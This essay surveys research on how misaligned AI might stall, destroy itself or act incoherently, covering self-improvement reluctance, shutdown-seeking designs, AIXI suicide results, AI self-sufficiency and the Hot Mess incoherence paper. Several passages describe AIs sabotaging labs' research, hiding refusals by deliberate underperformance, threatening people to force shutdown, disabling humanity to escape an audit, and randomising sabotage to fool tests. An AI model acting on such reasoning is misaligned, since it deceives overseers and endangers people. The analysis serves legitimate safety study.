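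An agent that has seen a thousand earlier versions of itself leave the button unpressed has excellent evidence that the next version will do the same, so it can press the button itself. The paradox therefore mainly threatens agents that trust an abstract argument about their successors over their own record. Testing would expose the fault on any short task. If a task comes up only once and has benefits that arrive decades later, there would be no record to learn from, but the system could still get on with its other tasks.

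### When nothing changes the total

A system might act promptly on ordinary tasks and still conclude that its actions are pointless. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom, 2011) describes this problem for moral theories that judge actions by the total amount of good and bad in the world. According to modern cosmology, the universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many happy and unhappy people. One person can affect only a finite amount of good. Since ∞ + 1 = ∞, no action would change the total, and the theory would be indifferent between all of them. Philosophers call this *infinitarian paralysis*.

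Bostrom was writing about ethics, but the same arithmetic applies to paperclips. If an AI's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips that exist anywhere, and an infinite universe already contains infinitely many, building another factory doesn't increase the total. The hospital system doesn't have this problem, because its register holds a finite number.

Several decision rules avoid the paralysis:

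- *Expansionism* adds up value inside a region and lets the region grow. If one option stays ahead in every sufficiently large region, it is better, even though both totals are infinite. A sphere that grows outwards from the new factory always contains one factory's worth of extra paperclips.
- Hyperreal numbers include infinite quantities that do change when something finite is added, so that ω + 1 is greater than ω. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses them to give an infinite world a value, but concedes that the method needs substantial further development before it could work in a physically realistic universe.
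- A bounded domain leaves out most of the universe, for example by counting only what the agent can affect.
- Discounting by time can make an infinite future add up to a finite amount.

*Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* lists the first three among the proposed solutions, along with a version of discounting. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022) find that under many ways of extending ordinary totals to infinite worlds, an agent that can affect only a finite part of the universe may reason as if the rest did not exist.

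Uncertainty could also let an agent escape paralysis. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) defends a rule based on *stochastic dominance*, which favours an option if it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some of them. Suppose an agent gives a 49.5% chance to a world of infinite good, 49.5% to a world of infinite bad and 1% to a finite world. In the finite world, acting raises the value from 10 to 11. The expected value is undefined whether or not the agent acts, because it involves subtracting infinity from infinity. But acting gives a 50.5% chance of a value of at least 11, compared with 49.5% for doing nothing, and is at least as likely to reach every other level, so the rule tells the agent to act.

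Some of these repairs create new dangers. Bostrom warns of "fanaticism", in which a tiny chance of an infinite gain outweighs any finite consideration. Tarsney and Wilkinson also regard improbable physical scenarios with infinite effects as an unsolved problem. An AI that had overcome its paralysis in this way might use every resource it could get to pursue a tiny chance of producing infinitely many paperclips, regardless of the harm to people around it.

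Paralysis is also a weaker reason to expect a stall than its name suggests. An agent that is indifferent between all actions has no more reason to do nothing than to do anything else. What it does depends on how its software breaks ties, so it might stop or carry on from habit. Because it is indifferent, it also has no motive to repair its decision rule, so the repair would have to come from training or from people.

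Training makes this fault unlikely to appear late. Engineers reward finite results on finite tasks, so a system that gave up whenever it considered an infinite universe would score badly. A model trained on ordinary books and articles would also have met that idea already. A sudden stall would require the system to start applying its goal literally to the whole universe only after people had stopped checking its work.

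### Declining to build a successor

The Löbian obstacle leaves an agent unable to justify improving itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that an AI might be able to improve itself but not want to, because a stronger successor would threaten it for the same reasons that a strong AI threatens people. Forecasts of catastrophe often assume that an AI would want to improve itself, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

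If engineers reward an AI for making paperclips and all its training examples involve bending wire, it might come to value bending. If it then trains a stronger successor on the same reward, the successor might discover that casting paperclips in moulds is faster and come to value casting. The engineers would see an improvement, but the successor would cast metal that the first AI wanted to bend. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when a system learns a goal that merely accompanied reward during training.

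Other methods have their own problems. If the AI wants to maximise the metal that *it* bends, an exact copy would be a competitor. Running the same software on faster hardware is safer, but it might involve building a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

What the AI does depends on three capabilities, namely improving itself, recognising that a successor might have different goals, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib considers every order in which they could arrive:

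| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, recognition, alignment | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, recognition | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognition, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognition, alignment, improvement | Waits until it has the other two | Low |
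| Alignment first, the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers the third row by far the most likely, because easier problems usually get solved first. Most people can understand why a powerful AI with different goals is dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not yet very good at machine-learning research, though models have since taken on much more of that work. He predicts that progress will level off around human ability, at least if the decision is up to the AIs. He finds the last row less alarming than it looks, because if alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon themselves.

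The plateau would limit how capable the AI became, but the AI could still use the abilities it had. Salib says an unimproved AI might hack, deceive people or control weapons. It might even enforce the plateau by corrupting laboratories' data, planting bugs in their code and damaging their hardware. People might also build a superhuman AI without the unimproved AI's help, and Salib expects such a system to solve alignment before people do and then go on improving. His argument therefore offers little protection against a superintelligence that already exists.

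It also assumes that the AI judges its successors by the goals it has now. The "hedonistic" agent of the previous section scores the future by whatever goal it will have then, so it would not mind turning into something else.

Even an AI that cares about its present goal might decide to take the risk. Let w be the share of its goal that it expects to achieve if it waits, s the chance that a successor would keep the goal, and g the share that such a successor would achieve. If a successor with a different goal is worth nothing to it, building one is the better choice when

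s × g > w

With s = 0.3 and g = 0.9, the left side is 0.27. An AI that expects to achieve half of its goal unaided (w = 0.5) would wait, but one that expects the company to replace it next month might put w at 0.05 and would go ahead. Salib treats the threat of replacement as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it could just as easily lead them to improve themselves early.

Competition between AIs adds to the pressure to improve. Salib suggests that they could agree to hold back by showing one another their code, and that there may be only a few of them at first. He concedes in a footnote that reading another system's code for its plans may be very difficult. An AI would need a similar skill to check a successor's goals, so AIs that could make such an agreement reliable might soon be able to improve without the risk that led them to hold back.

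Developers could deal more simply with a model that openly refused to work on its successor, by retraining it or giving the work to another model. Salib himself mentions narrow tools that are unaware of their own goals and so have nothing to protect. A refusal would be more likely to last if the model hid it, for example by doing the research slightly badly.

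## Self-destruction by choice or by mistake

A stalled system might start acting again by itself, whereas self-destruction leaves nothing running. A system might destroy itself on purpose because it expects nothing better from continuing, or it might do so by mistake by breaking something it needs, such as its own code or the power grid.

### Death as a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies the choice to self-destruct in AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. At each step, AIXI takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and so can't act again. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, the missing 0.03 is its estimate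 of the chance that it is about to die.

The steps after death add nothing to the agent's expected total reward. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent therefore behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. Nobody has to program this behaviour into it. Whether the agent prefers death depends on the rewards it would get by staying alive.

Suppose an agent receives −0.1 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9. Continuing for ever is worth

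−0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1

If an agent receives −0.1 at each step, continuing is worth −1 and death is worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. If its engineers add 0.2 to every reward, each step brings +0.1, continuing is worth +1, and the agent avoids death.

Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change how an agent ranks plans that all run forever. The extra 0.2 per step raises the value of each plan by 2. But an agent that dies immediately gets none of the extra reward, so the addition can change whether it prefers to die. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that knows how its environment works will take an action that leads to certain death whenever it can if all rewards are negative. If no rewards are negative, it avoids such actions, provided it has a better option.

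In practice, good and bad periods would alternate. If the agent expects −0.1 for k steps and +0.1 from then on, its future is worth 2 × 0.9^k − 1 at a discount factor of 0.9. It will therefore keep running if it expects six bad steps, but erase itself if it expects seven. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would tolerate 692. A hospital system that gives more weight to the future would therefore survive a bad winter that might lead one that gives it less weight to erase itself.

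This result depends on the system having a goal that covers only what happens while it is running. If its goal were to reduce patient deaths rather than to improve its score, switching itself off would not help, because patients would go on dying after it shut down.

The agent also chooses death only if its best available plan is worth less than zero, and a more capable system can find better plans. If the hospital system could write a large positive number into its register, it would do that instead of erasing itself. Greater intelligence therefore makes this kind of self-destruction less likely, unless the reward stays below zero whatever the system does.

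Engineers could impose such a limit on purpose. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest it as a tripwire, because an agent with only negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it was able to, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to end itself is a significant design problem.

### Systems designed to seek shutdown

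Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI would shut itself down immediately if it could, so its engineers put obstacles in the way. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and people offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. If the AI secretly learns to hack, as the engineers fear, it will use the skill to open the safe and shut itself down instead of escaping.

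Shutdown is attractive as a goal partly because it is easier to define than human flourishing. Engineers could define it as computing use below some threshold. The goal also has an end, since an AI that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded. An AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it might keep collecting resources to make spares and check the count.

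The main objection, which Nate Soares and co-authors raised in 2015, is that an AI that wants to be switched off has a reason to manipulate people into doing it. Goldstein and Robinson imagine asking one for cute pictures of animals and getting disturbing pictures instead. A superintelligence might threaten to cut the power to intensive-care wards. A worse threat would make people switch it off faster, but the AI would have to leave someone able to do so.

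Goldstein and Robinson see this as a problem of designing the obstacles correctly. They suggest punishing bad behaviour with a "slow shutdown", which reduces the AI's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer speed up its own shutdown. Doing the work would then be the quicker way to a full shutdown. If the first design fails, the AI switches off and the engineers adjust the next version.

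This reply works well for disturbing pictures but is much weaker for a superintelligence, which might kill people on its first attempt or prevent them from imposing the slow shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson leave open whether any set of obstacles would work for a superintelligence. Making the button easier for the AI to reach makes the design safer, but the AI then does less work before pressing it.

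In their footnotes, Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI that regards all its copies as parts of itself might try to destroy the world to make sure that none survive. They add that training might teach an AI to value the number of times it shuts down, which would give it a reason to make sure that people kept restarting it. An AI might also build helpers that don't share its goal. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make safe helpers, for the same reasons that people want safe AIs. But an AI whose only goal is to shut down has little reason to care what its helpers do afterwards.

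It is hard to design an agent that neither seeks nor resists its own end. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value. In the reward example, the agent is indifferent to death only if continuing is worth exactly zero. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cautions that such arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they support fears of an existential catastrophe. A forecast that real systems would destroy themselves needs similar support.

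Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, aims for this middle. The subtitle calls the result "The Suicidal AI", but the proposed system has no wish to end. Let U be its utility and G the degree to which it achieves its final goal, and let s and s′ be two states of the world that differ only in whether the system is running. It is existentially indifferent if

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

An indifferent AI values its own survival only as far as survival helps its goal. A shutdown-seeking AI would press an unguarded off switch, while an indifferent one would leave it alone unless pressing it served the goal. But an ordinary paperclip maximiser also fits this definition of indifference, and it would resist shutdown to make more paperclips. Mao accepts that an indifferent system might resist shutdown to serve its goal, and proposes forbidding it from using its own existence as a variable in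 its plans. The system might get round the ban by planning for "task continuity" instead, and Mao leaves open whether the ban would still hold after the system improved itself.

### Faults in its own code

Good engineers test an update on a separate machine and keep the old version, and a superintelligence that rewrote its own code could do the same. Faults that appeared immediately would then rarely be fatal. A more dangerous fault would not appear until every copy had the update, perhaps because it was triggered by a certain date or by a memory store that took a year to fill.

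Having many copies of an AI gives little protection against a fatal fault they all share. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, point out that AI systems with the same model weights, training infrastructure and computers can fail together. If ten unrelated designs each had a 1% chance of a fatal fault, the chance of losing all of them would be one in 10²⁰. For ten copies of a single design, which would all have the same fault, it would still be 1%.

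A superintelligence could reduce this risk by keeping several different versions of itself, but those versions might end up with different goals. Salib expects the same danger to make an AI wary of building a successor. Identical copies would preserve the goal but share every fault.

After a shared failure, somebody has to restart the system. Lo and Zhao note that people currently do much of this work, but in the fully automated world that Growiec and Prettner describe, people might no longer know how to do it.

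### Running out of people, power and chips

A misaligned system might also destroy itself by killing or disabling the people who keep it running. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that killing everyone in a society like today's would be suicide for the AI. Power stations need staff and spare parts. The graphics processors that run AI models last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on a few specialised companies around the world. Much of these companies' knowledge exists only in their engineers' minds.

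The forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls an AI population *self-sufficient* if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its power supply and buildings and replace its robots. To grow, it would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build new data centres. Escaping to other computers would not make a system self-sufficient, because those computers need electricity and spare parts too.

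No AI system is close to this today. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output to zero. She guesses that even AI research, which needs little physical work, would stop within weeks if only AI agents were left to do it.

Nobody has measured how long the computers would keep running. The lifetime of the processors sets a rough limit of several years, but the power would probably fail much sooner. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) reports that some US military bases cut off from the grid took more than a week to start their backup generators, even with people there to start them. A small system with its own solar panels and a few robots could last longer by scavenging parts, but it would still have to learn to make new chips before the old ones wore out.

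Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will stop needing people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra gives better than even odds that AI will be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks that poor control software is the main thing holding back humanoid robots, and that better AI would fix it. Lee points to the hardware. No robot hand matches a human one, and a robot is little use if its elbow motor wears out after a week. He also suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks intact.

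Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She expects AI to learn the engineers' unwritten skills, partly because companies would profit from training it to. AI could also direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, so it might need far fewer experts long before it could do without people. Lee agrees that this is possible in theory but thinks sustaining AI would still take tens of millions of people, because some work, such as mining in Chile, needs people on site.

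In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast a machine economy could grow once AI can do all human cognitive work. He uses US government tables for 2017 showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines such as robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes did all the physical work and the economy reinvested its output, production could double roughly every year. Raw materials would not be a serious obstacle, since mining accounts for only about 1% of output.

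Today's economy is a much less favourable starting point because, as Binder notes, it has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to build more. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at first, and robot production to reach tens of millions of units within a few years. People would still be working during this period, and more of them might move into factories.

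A system that lost its people at the start would have a harder task. Suppose it had 10,000 usable robots and needed 10 million. That would take ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year, which is longer than its processors would normally last. Even ten years is optimistic, because Binder's yearly doubling assumes that robots already do every job. The latest doubling of the world's robot stock took six years, according to *The Industrial Explosion*, and at that pace the system would need sixty years. It could gain time by running fewer copies of itself and using the idle processors as spares.

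A few missing skills also matter more without people to fill in. Binder argues that if machines could do 19 out of 20 tasks, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people would move into the remaining task. Without people, that one task could stop production entirely.

The dependence gives people some protection. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, AI systems that can't restore themselves become weaker as the human population declines, which reduces the harm they do. Under the model's assumptions, they never drive humanity to extinction. But the protection works through gradual feedback between the two populations, so a system that could kill everyone in a week would not weaken soon enough to prevent it.

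### War between rival AIs

Two misaligned superintelligences might want the same power stations and chip factories for different purposes. If they fought over them, they could destroy what both need to keep running. This is easier because much of the supply chain is concentrated in a few places. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), China controls 80–90% of the world's refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths. A losing system might be able to cut off that supply even if it could not capture it.

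Intelligent rivals would have a strong reason to make a deal. Suppose two rivals each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 30% of the resources and leave the rest to the winner. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the present total to each. Both would do better with any division that gives each more than 35%, and a superintelligence should be able to see that.

The deal might still fail if one side is growing faster. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If system A will soon be four times as strong as system B, B's chance of winning a later war might fall to one in five, and fighting would then be worth only 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% to B. A could reopen the deal and offer B little more than that. If B is patient and expects this, it prefers to fight now, while fighting is worth 35%.

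Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Both sides may understand the situation perfectly and still fight, because A can't make a promise that B has reason to believe. Greater intelligence would help if it let the systems build a joint successor that served both their goals, or check each other's code, as Salib suggests. If they fought anyway, one system might win and take over instead of both being destroyed.

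### What a superintelligence would foresee

A system clever enough to defeat humanity would know it needs electricity. Cotra concludes that an AI that wanted to survive would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, and that it might manipulate or coerce people into building what it needed. Killing power-station staff without a replacement is therefore the easiest mistake for it to avoid.

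AI Impacts accepts that an AI might work out how to run the whole supply chain but argues that it could not be sure without trying. People would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would detect its hidden goals. A commenter objects that the essay never seriously tries to solve these problems from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious partial solutions, which is a fair criticism of some of the obstacles. For example, a superintelligence could persuade companies to automate their factories by showing them the savings, and so get practice without arousing suspicion. But if the settings that keep a machine working exist only in a technician's memory, the system can't deduce them and has to learn them by observation or trial and error while it can still survive its failures.

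Even an agent of unlimited intelligence can misjudge a fatal risk, because it cannot learn about that risk by trial and error. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI, a theoretical model of such an agent, becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course falls to zero, even if the true chance does not, because only dying could correct the estimate.

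Suppose a system thinks it equally likely that its updates are safe or that each one has a 1% chance of destroying every copy of it. After surviving 100 updates, it would give the 1% risk a probability of 27%, and after 500, less than 1%. If 1,000 such systems really faced that risk, about seven would survive 500 updates, and each would be more than 99% sure that its updates were safe.

A real system could partly correct for this by studying the engineering or watching other systems fail. AIXI itself still believes in dangers it has always avoided, such as a cliff it has never jumped off. The error is most likely to persist for events that would destroy all copies at once, because they leave no survivors to learn from.

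Foresight also doesn't help a system that cares only about the near future, because it won't care that its processors will wear out in six years. AI Impacts observes that such a system would also have less reason to seize resources.

A system with long-term goals might choose a course that will probably destroy it. Suppose an audit is about to reveal its real goal, and it has a 95% chance of being erased if it waits. If it disables everyone now, it has a 10% chance of surviving without people. That is double the 5% chance it has by waiting, so disabling everyone is the better choice by the standard of its own goal.

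## Failing without any stable goal

A system would stall or destroy itself on purpose only if it had a goal that made doing so attractive. But a very capable system might have no goal that lasts from one attempt to the next, like the hospital system that discharges patients early on Monday and discharges nobody on Tuesday. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher then at Google Brain, argued in an essay that advanced AI is more likely to go wrong in this way than by consistently pursuing a bad goal. According to his *hot mess theory*, more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

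Sohl-Dickstein questions an assumption in the usual argument for catastrophe, that a superintelligence would be "supercoherent", meaning much more consistent in pursuing its goals than any person or institution. He points out that people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly sabotage themselves. When a language model does something odd, the cause is usually a detail of the prompt or a random seed rather than a rival goal. He also thinks that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint, which should be harder to meet the more complex a system becomes.

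### Ranking sixty creatures, companies and machines

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human organisations. Five people, including one of those four, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the 14 knew the hypothesis.

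Raters tended to rank the more intelligent entities as less coherent, and this held within each group: living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. They also ranked machine-learning models as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein describes the survey as a pilot whose results are suggestive rather than definitive.

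The disagreement may come from the question, which combined how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behaviour, how self-consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided undermining itself. An entity can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A participant in an online discussion agrees that Google was more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable now. A large company pursues more goals than a small one, but its departments don't necessarily cancel out one another's work. Sohl-Dickstein also raises the possibility that people find the plans of smarter creatures harder to follow and mistake them for confusion. Crows, for example, might be as coherent as sea anemones but have motives that are harder for us to work out.

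The survey therefore gives some reason to think that smarter entities have more complicated aims. It provides much less evidence about whether they undermine their own efforts, which would stop a superintelligence from carrying out a plan.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with a measurement. The group includes Sohl-Dickstein, now at the AI company Anthropic. They gave a model the same question many times and split its average squared error into two parts:

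error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no common direction.

Suppose two models recommend a dose of a drug, and the right dose is 100 mg. Model A always recommends 110 mg. Model B recommends 98 mg half the time and 114 mg the other half, so its recommendations average 106 mg.

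| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Model B | 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |

The models are equally inaccurate, but the fixes differ. Engineers could fix A by subtracting 10 mg from every answer, but averaging its answers would not help. For B, they could average four independent answers, which would reduce the variance to 16, the error to 52 and the incoherence to about 0.31.

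Hägele and colleagues ran their main tests in summer 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. Newer models have since overtaken these. The tasks included answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and broader knowledge questions (MMLU), repairing faults in real software (SWE-bench), and answering questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

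They collected at least 30 samples per question. On the two knowledge tests, they put ten sets of example questions in the prompt and sampled three answers with each set. Answers such as "B" and "C" have no numerical distance between them, so they prompted the leading models for the probability that each option was correct and used versions of the formula designed for probabilities. On SWE-bench, they ran each of 500 tasks 30 times and recorded which of the software's automatic tests passed.

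### Longer reasoning and scattered errors

The most consistent result was that errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, which held on every task and for every leading model. On one safety question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4's choice between two answers changed with almost every sample. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, but it still shows that one answer about self-preservation may not reflect a stable wish to survive.

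They did not test why incoherence increases with length, but they suggest an explanation. A language model starts each step from where the previous one ended, so random errors accumulate unless something corrects them.

The explanation is incomplete, because systematic errors also accumulate, and faster. Suppose each step adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a constant push of 0.1 in one direction. After n independent steps, the variance is n and the squared bias is 0.01n². Incoherence is then about 0.91 after 10 steps, 0.5 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000. Even a weak but constant aim would eventually outweigh the noise. Measured incoherence rises instead of falling, which suggests that these models had no such constant push on these tasks. We can't infer from this what would happen to a system that had one.

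Difficulty could also produce the trend, since models reason longer about harder questions. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same question into those that used more reasoning than the median and those that used less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the longer attempts were much more incoherent.

A critic of the paper offers another explanation for this comparison. A short line of reasoning may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to almost any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the question is built, regardless of which model answers it.

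Another of the paper's experiments raised the *reasoning budget*, a setting developers can use to let a model think for longer. This slightly reduced incoherence on GPQA in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made answers less consistent, a larger budget should have increased incoherence. Hägele and colleagues suspect that the extra budget helps models notice and correct mistakes, which might hide a harmful effect of length. Still, the simplest reading is that a model which spontaneously reasons for a long time is often unsure of the answer.

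More mistakes do not automatically mean more incoherence. Another critic assumes they do, and calls the whole trend trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are a form of variance. But suppose a model always fails the same one of ten tests on a short software task. Its error is 0.1, all of it bias. On a longer task, it fails each of ten tests 40% of the time, so its error is 0.4 and its incoherence is 0.6. If it failed the same four tests every time, its error would still be 0.4, but its incoherence would be zero. The trend therefore gives information about how models fail, and the usual pattern on long tasks is that the model sometimes succeeds.

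### Larger models

Sohl-Dickstein's original theory was about intelligence rather than reasoning length, and the evidence for it is mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, which they measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison reasoned about them. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on the easiest questions but more incoherent on the hardest, where bias fell faster than variance.

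The result depends partly on the model family. A critic points out that in Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence on MMLU fell as the models got larger in four of the five groups of questions, and rose only slightly in the hardest group. In Meta's Llama 3 models, it did not rise even in the hardest group. The critic concludes that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the paper's abstract emphasises the exceptions.

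One of the paper's authors replied that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of the three main comparisons link greater intelligence to more incoherent errors. But one of those two is the 2023 survey, and the other uses very small models, the largest with about 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

In that experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves in small steps to the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface. The training data contained 20,000 such descents. Each trained network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so networks headed for the bottom on average before they were large enough to reach it reliably.

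This is a clever way to test whether a system learns the right target before it learns to pursue one well. But the small networks missed the bottom because they lacked skill, not because they were aiming elsewhere. The critic is right that such failures reveal little about a capable system with a goal of its own. Each network always took its most likely next step, so the scatter came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

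Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. Their more modest claim, that making a model larger does not reliably make its errors more coherent, fits the data. The stronger theory, that more intelligence brings less coherence, has little support from real language models.

An independent comparison points in a similar direction. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured consistency separately from accuracy. If a model succeeds at a task in a share p of its attempts, its outcome consistency on that task is

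(2p − 1)²

A model that succeeds half the time scores 0 for consistency, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. One that always fails scores 1, because its behaviour is perfectly predictable. Consistency is one part of an overall reliability score, which also covers how well a model copes with disturbances and how accurately it states its confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which supports the view that reliability needs work of its own. But the theory in its original form predicts a decline in at least the consistency part of the score, and reliability overall improved slightly.

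### What a share of the error can hide

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can be close to 1 even when there is almost no error. The critic who pointed to the Gemma 3 results imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. At least 99.9% of its error would be incoherent, yet it would almost always hit its target, and it might be extremely dangerous if someone chose the wrong target. A model that gives the same useless answer to everything is perfectly coherent.

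If a model fails a software test in 3 of 30 runs, its error on that test is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias and 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.9. If it fails in 27 of the 30 runs, its incoherence is 0.1. For any single test of this kind, incoherence equals the model's success rate, so rare failures score as incoherent whatever causes them.

The author who replied accepts the point about the useless model but thinks the first case would be good news, because if a model's errors are nearly all variance, any unintended goal it pursues will differ between copies and from one day to the next. He makes an exception for a model that developers trained to pursue a bad goal.

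That exception covers the hospital system. The paper divides bias into two parts, the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people wanted. In the hospital system, the second gap is the difference between a high total in the register and healthy patients. Hägele and colleagues believe this gap was small in their test tasks, but they worry that it would become the main source of error as more capable models eliminated the other kinds. They recommend focusing relatively more on badly chosen objectives and on *reward hacking*, where a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

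Much of the early dispute was about the word "incoherence", which the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses and which suggests a muddled mind. After the criticism, the group renamed the quantity "error incoherence" and clarified that it does not measure how many errors a model makes or how consistently it behaves when it succeeds.

Another complaint is that the measure combines different kinds of failure. A contributor to the online discussion distinguishes three. In a hospital, for example, the system might read about a patient's allergy in the morning and lose that information by the afternoon. It might never open the page that mentions the allergy. Or it might take the allergy into account and still prescribe the drug because it weighs the risk badly. Repeating the warning just before the decision should prevent the first mistake, and prompting the system to look for missing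 information should prevent the second. The contributor expects lost information to explain most of the incoherence on long tasks, but nobody has tested these fixes on the paper's data. If the contributor is right, better memory could remove much of the incoherence without changing the system's goals.

The experiments also provide little evidence about a *schemer*, a system that hides its aims until it can act on them. One of the authors argues that scheming would appear as bias, since a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. But the bias would appear only if the test included the situation in which the schemer acts on its aims. If it behaves well whenever anyone is testing it, the few errors it still makes could be genuine, random mistakes.

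A schemer might also randomise on purpose. Another participant in the discussion notes that the best strategy in many games, such as poker, is to vary one's moves unpredictably. A system that deliberately sabotaged one run in a hundred to avoid detection would have an incoherence of 0.99 on the test it sabotaged. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a clearly defined correct answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals.

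The results are still relevant to a system with a wrong goal and a general ability to plan. Such a system should usually fail in the same direction, because it keeps finding the best route to that goal. For example, an agent that had learned to play a video game kept running to the right instead of collecting the coin. A defender of the paper argues that scattered errors are therefore evidence, though extremely weak, against the idea that planning skill carries over to new situations more easily than good goals do. Calling the evidence extremely weak seems fair for models that had no particular reason to pursue a wrong goal.

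### How much of its ability a system applies

Even if a superintelligence were less coherent than a person, it might achieve far more. Sohl-Dickstein says so himself, and suggests a rough formula:

effective capability = total capability × share applied coherently

Suppose a system has a total capability of 100 and applies 60% of it coherently. Its successor has a capability of 1,000 but applies only 20% of it coherently. Effective capability still rises from 60 to 200. If capability grows tenfold, the coherent share has to fall by more than a factor of ten for the successor to be less effective.

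Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something close to this share. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to choose two blocks to build the tallest possible tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error. To test how well the model could measure, researchers first asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured as carefully during the larger task. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's skills would allow 17 cm and it builds 16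 cm, it achieves half of the possible improvement over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.5.

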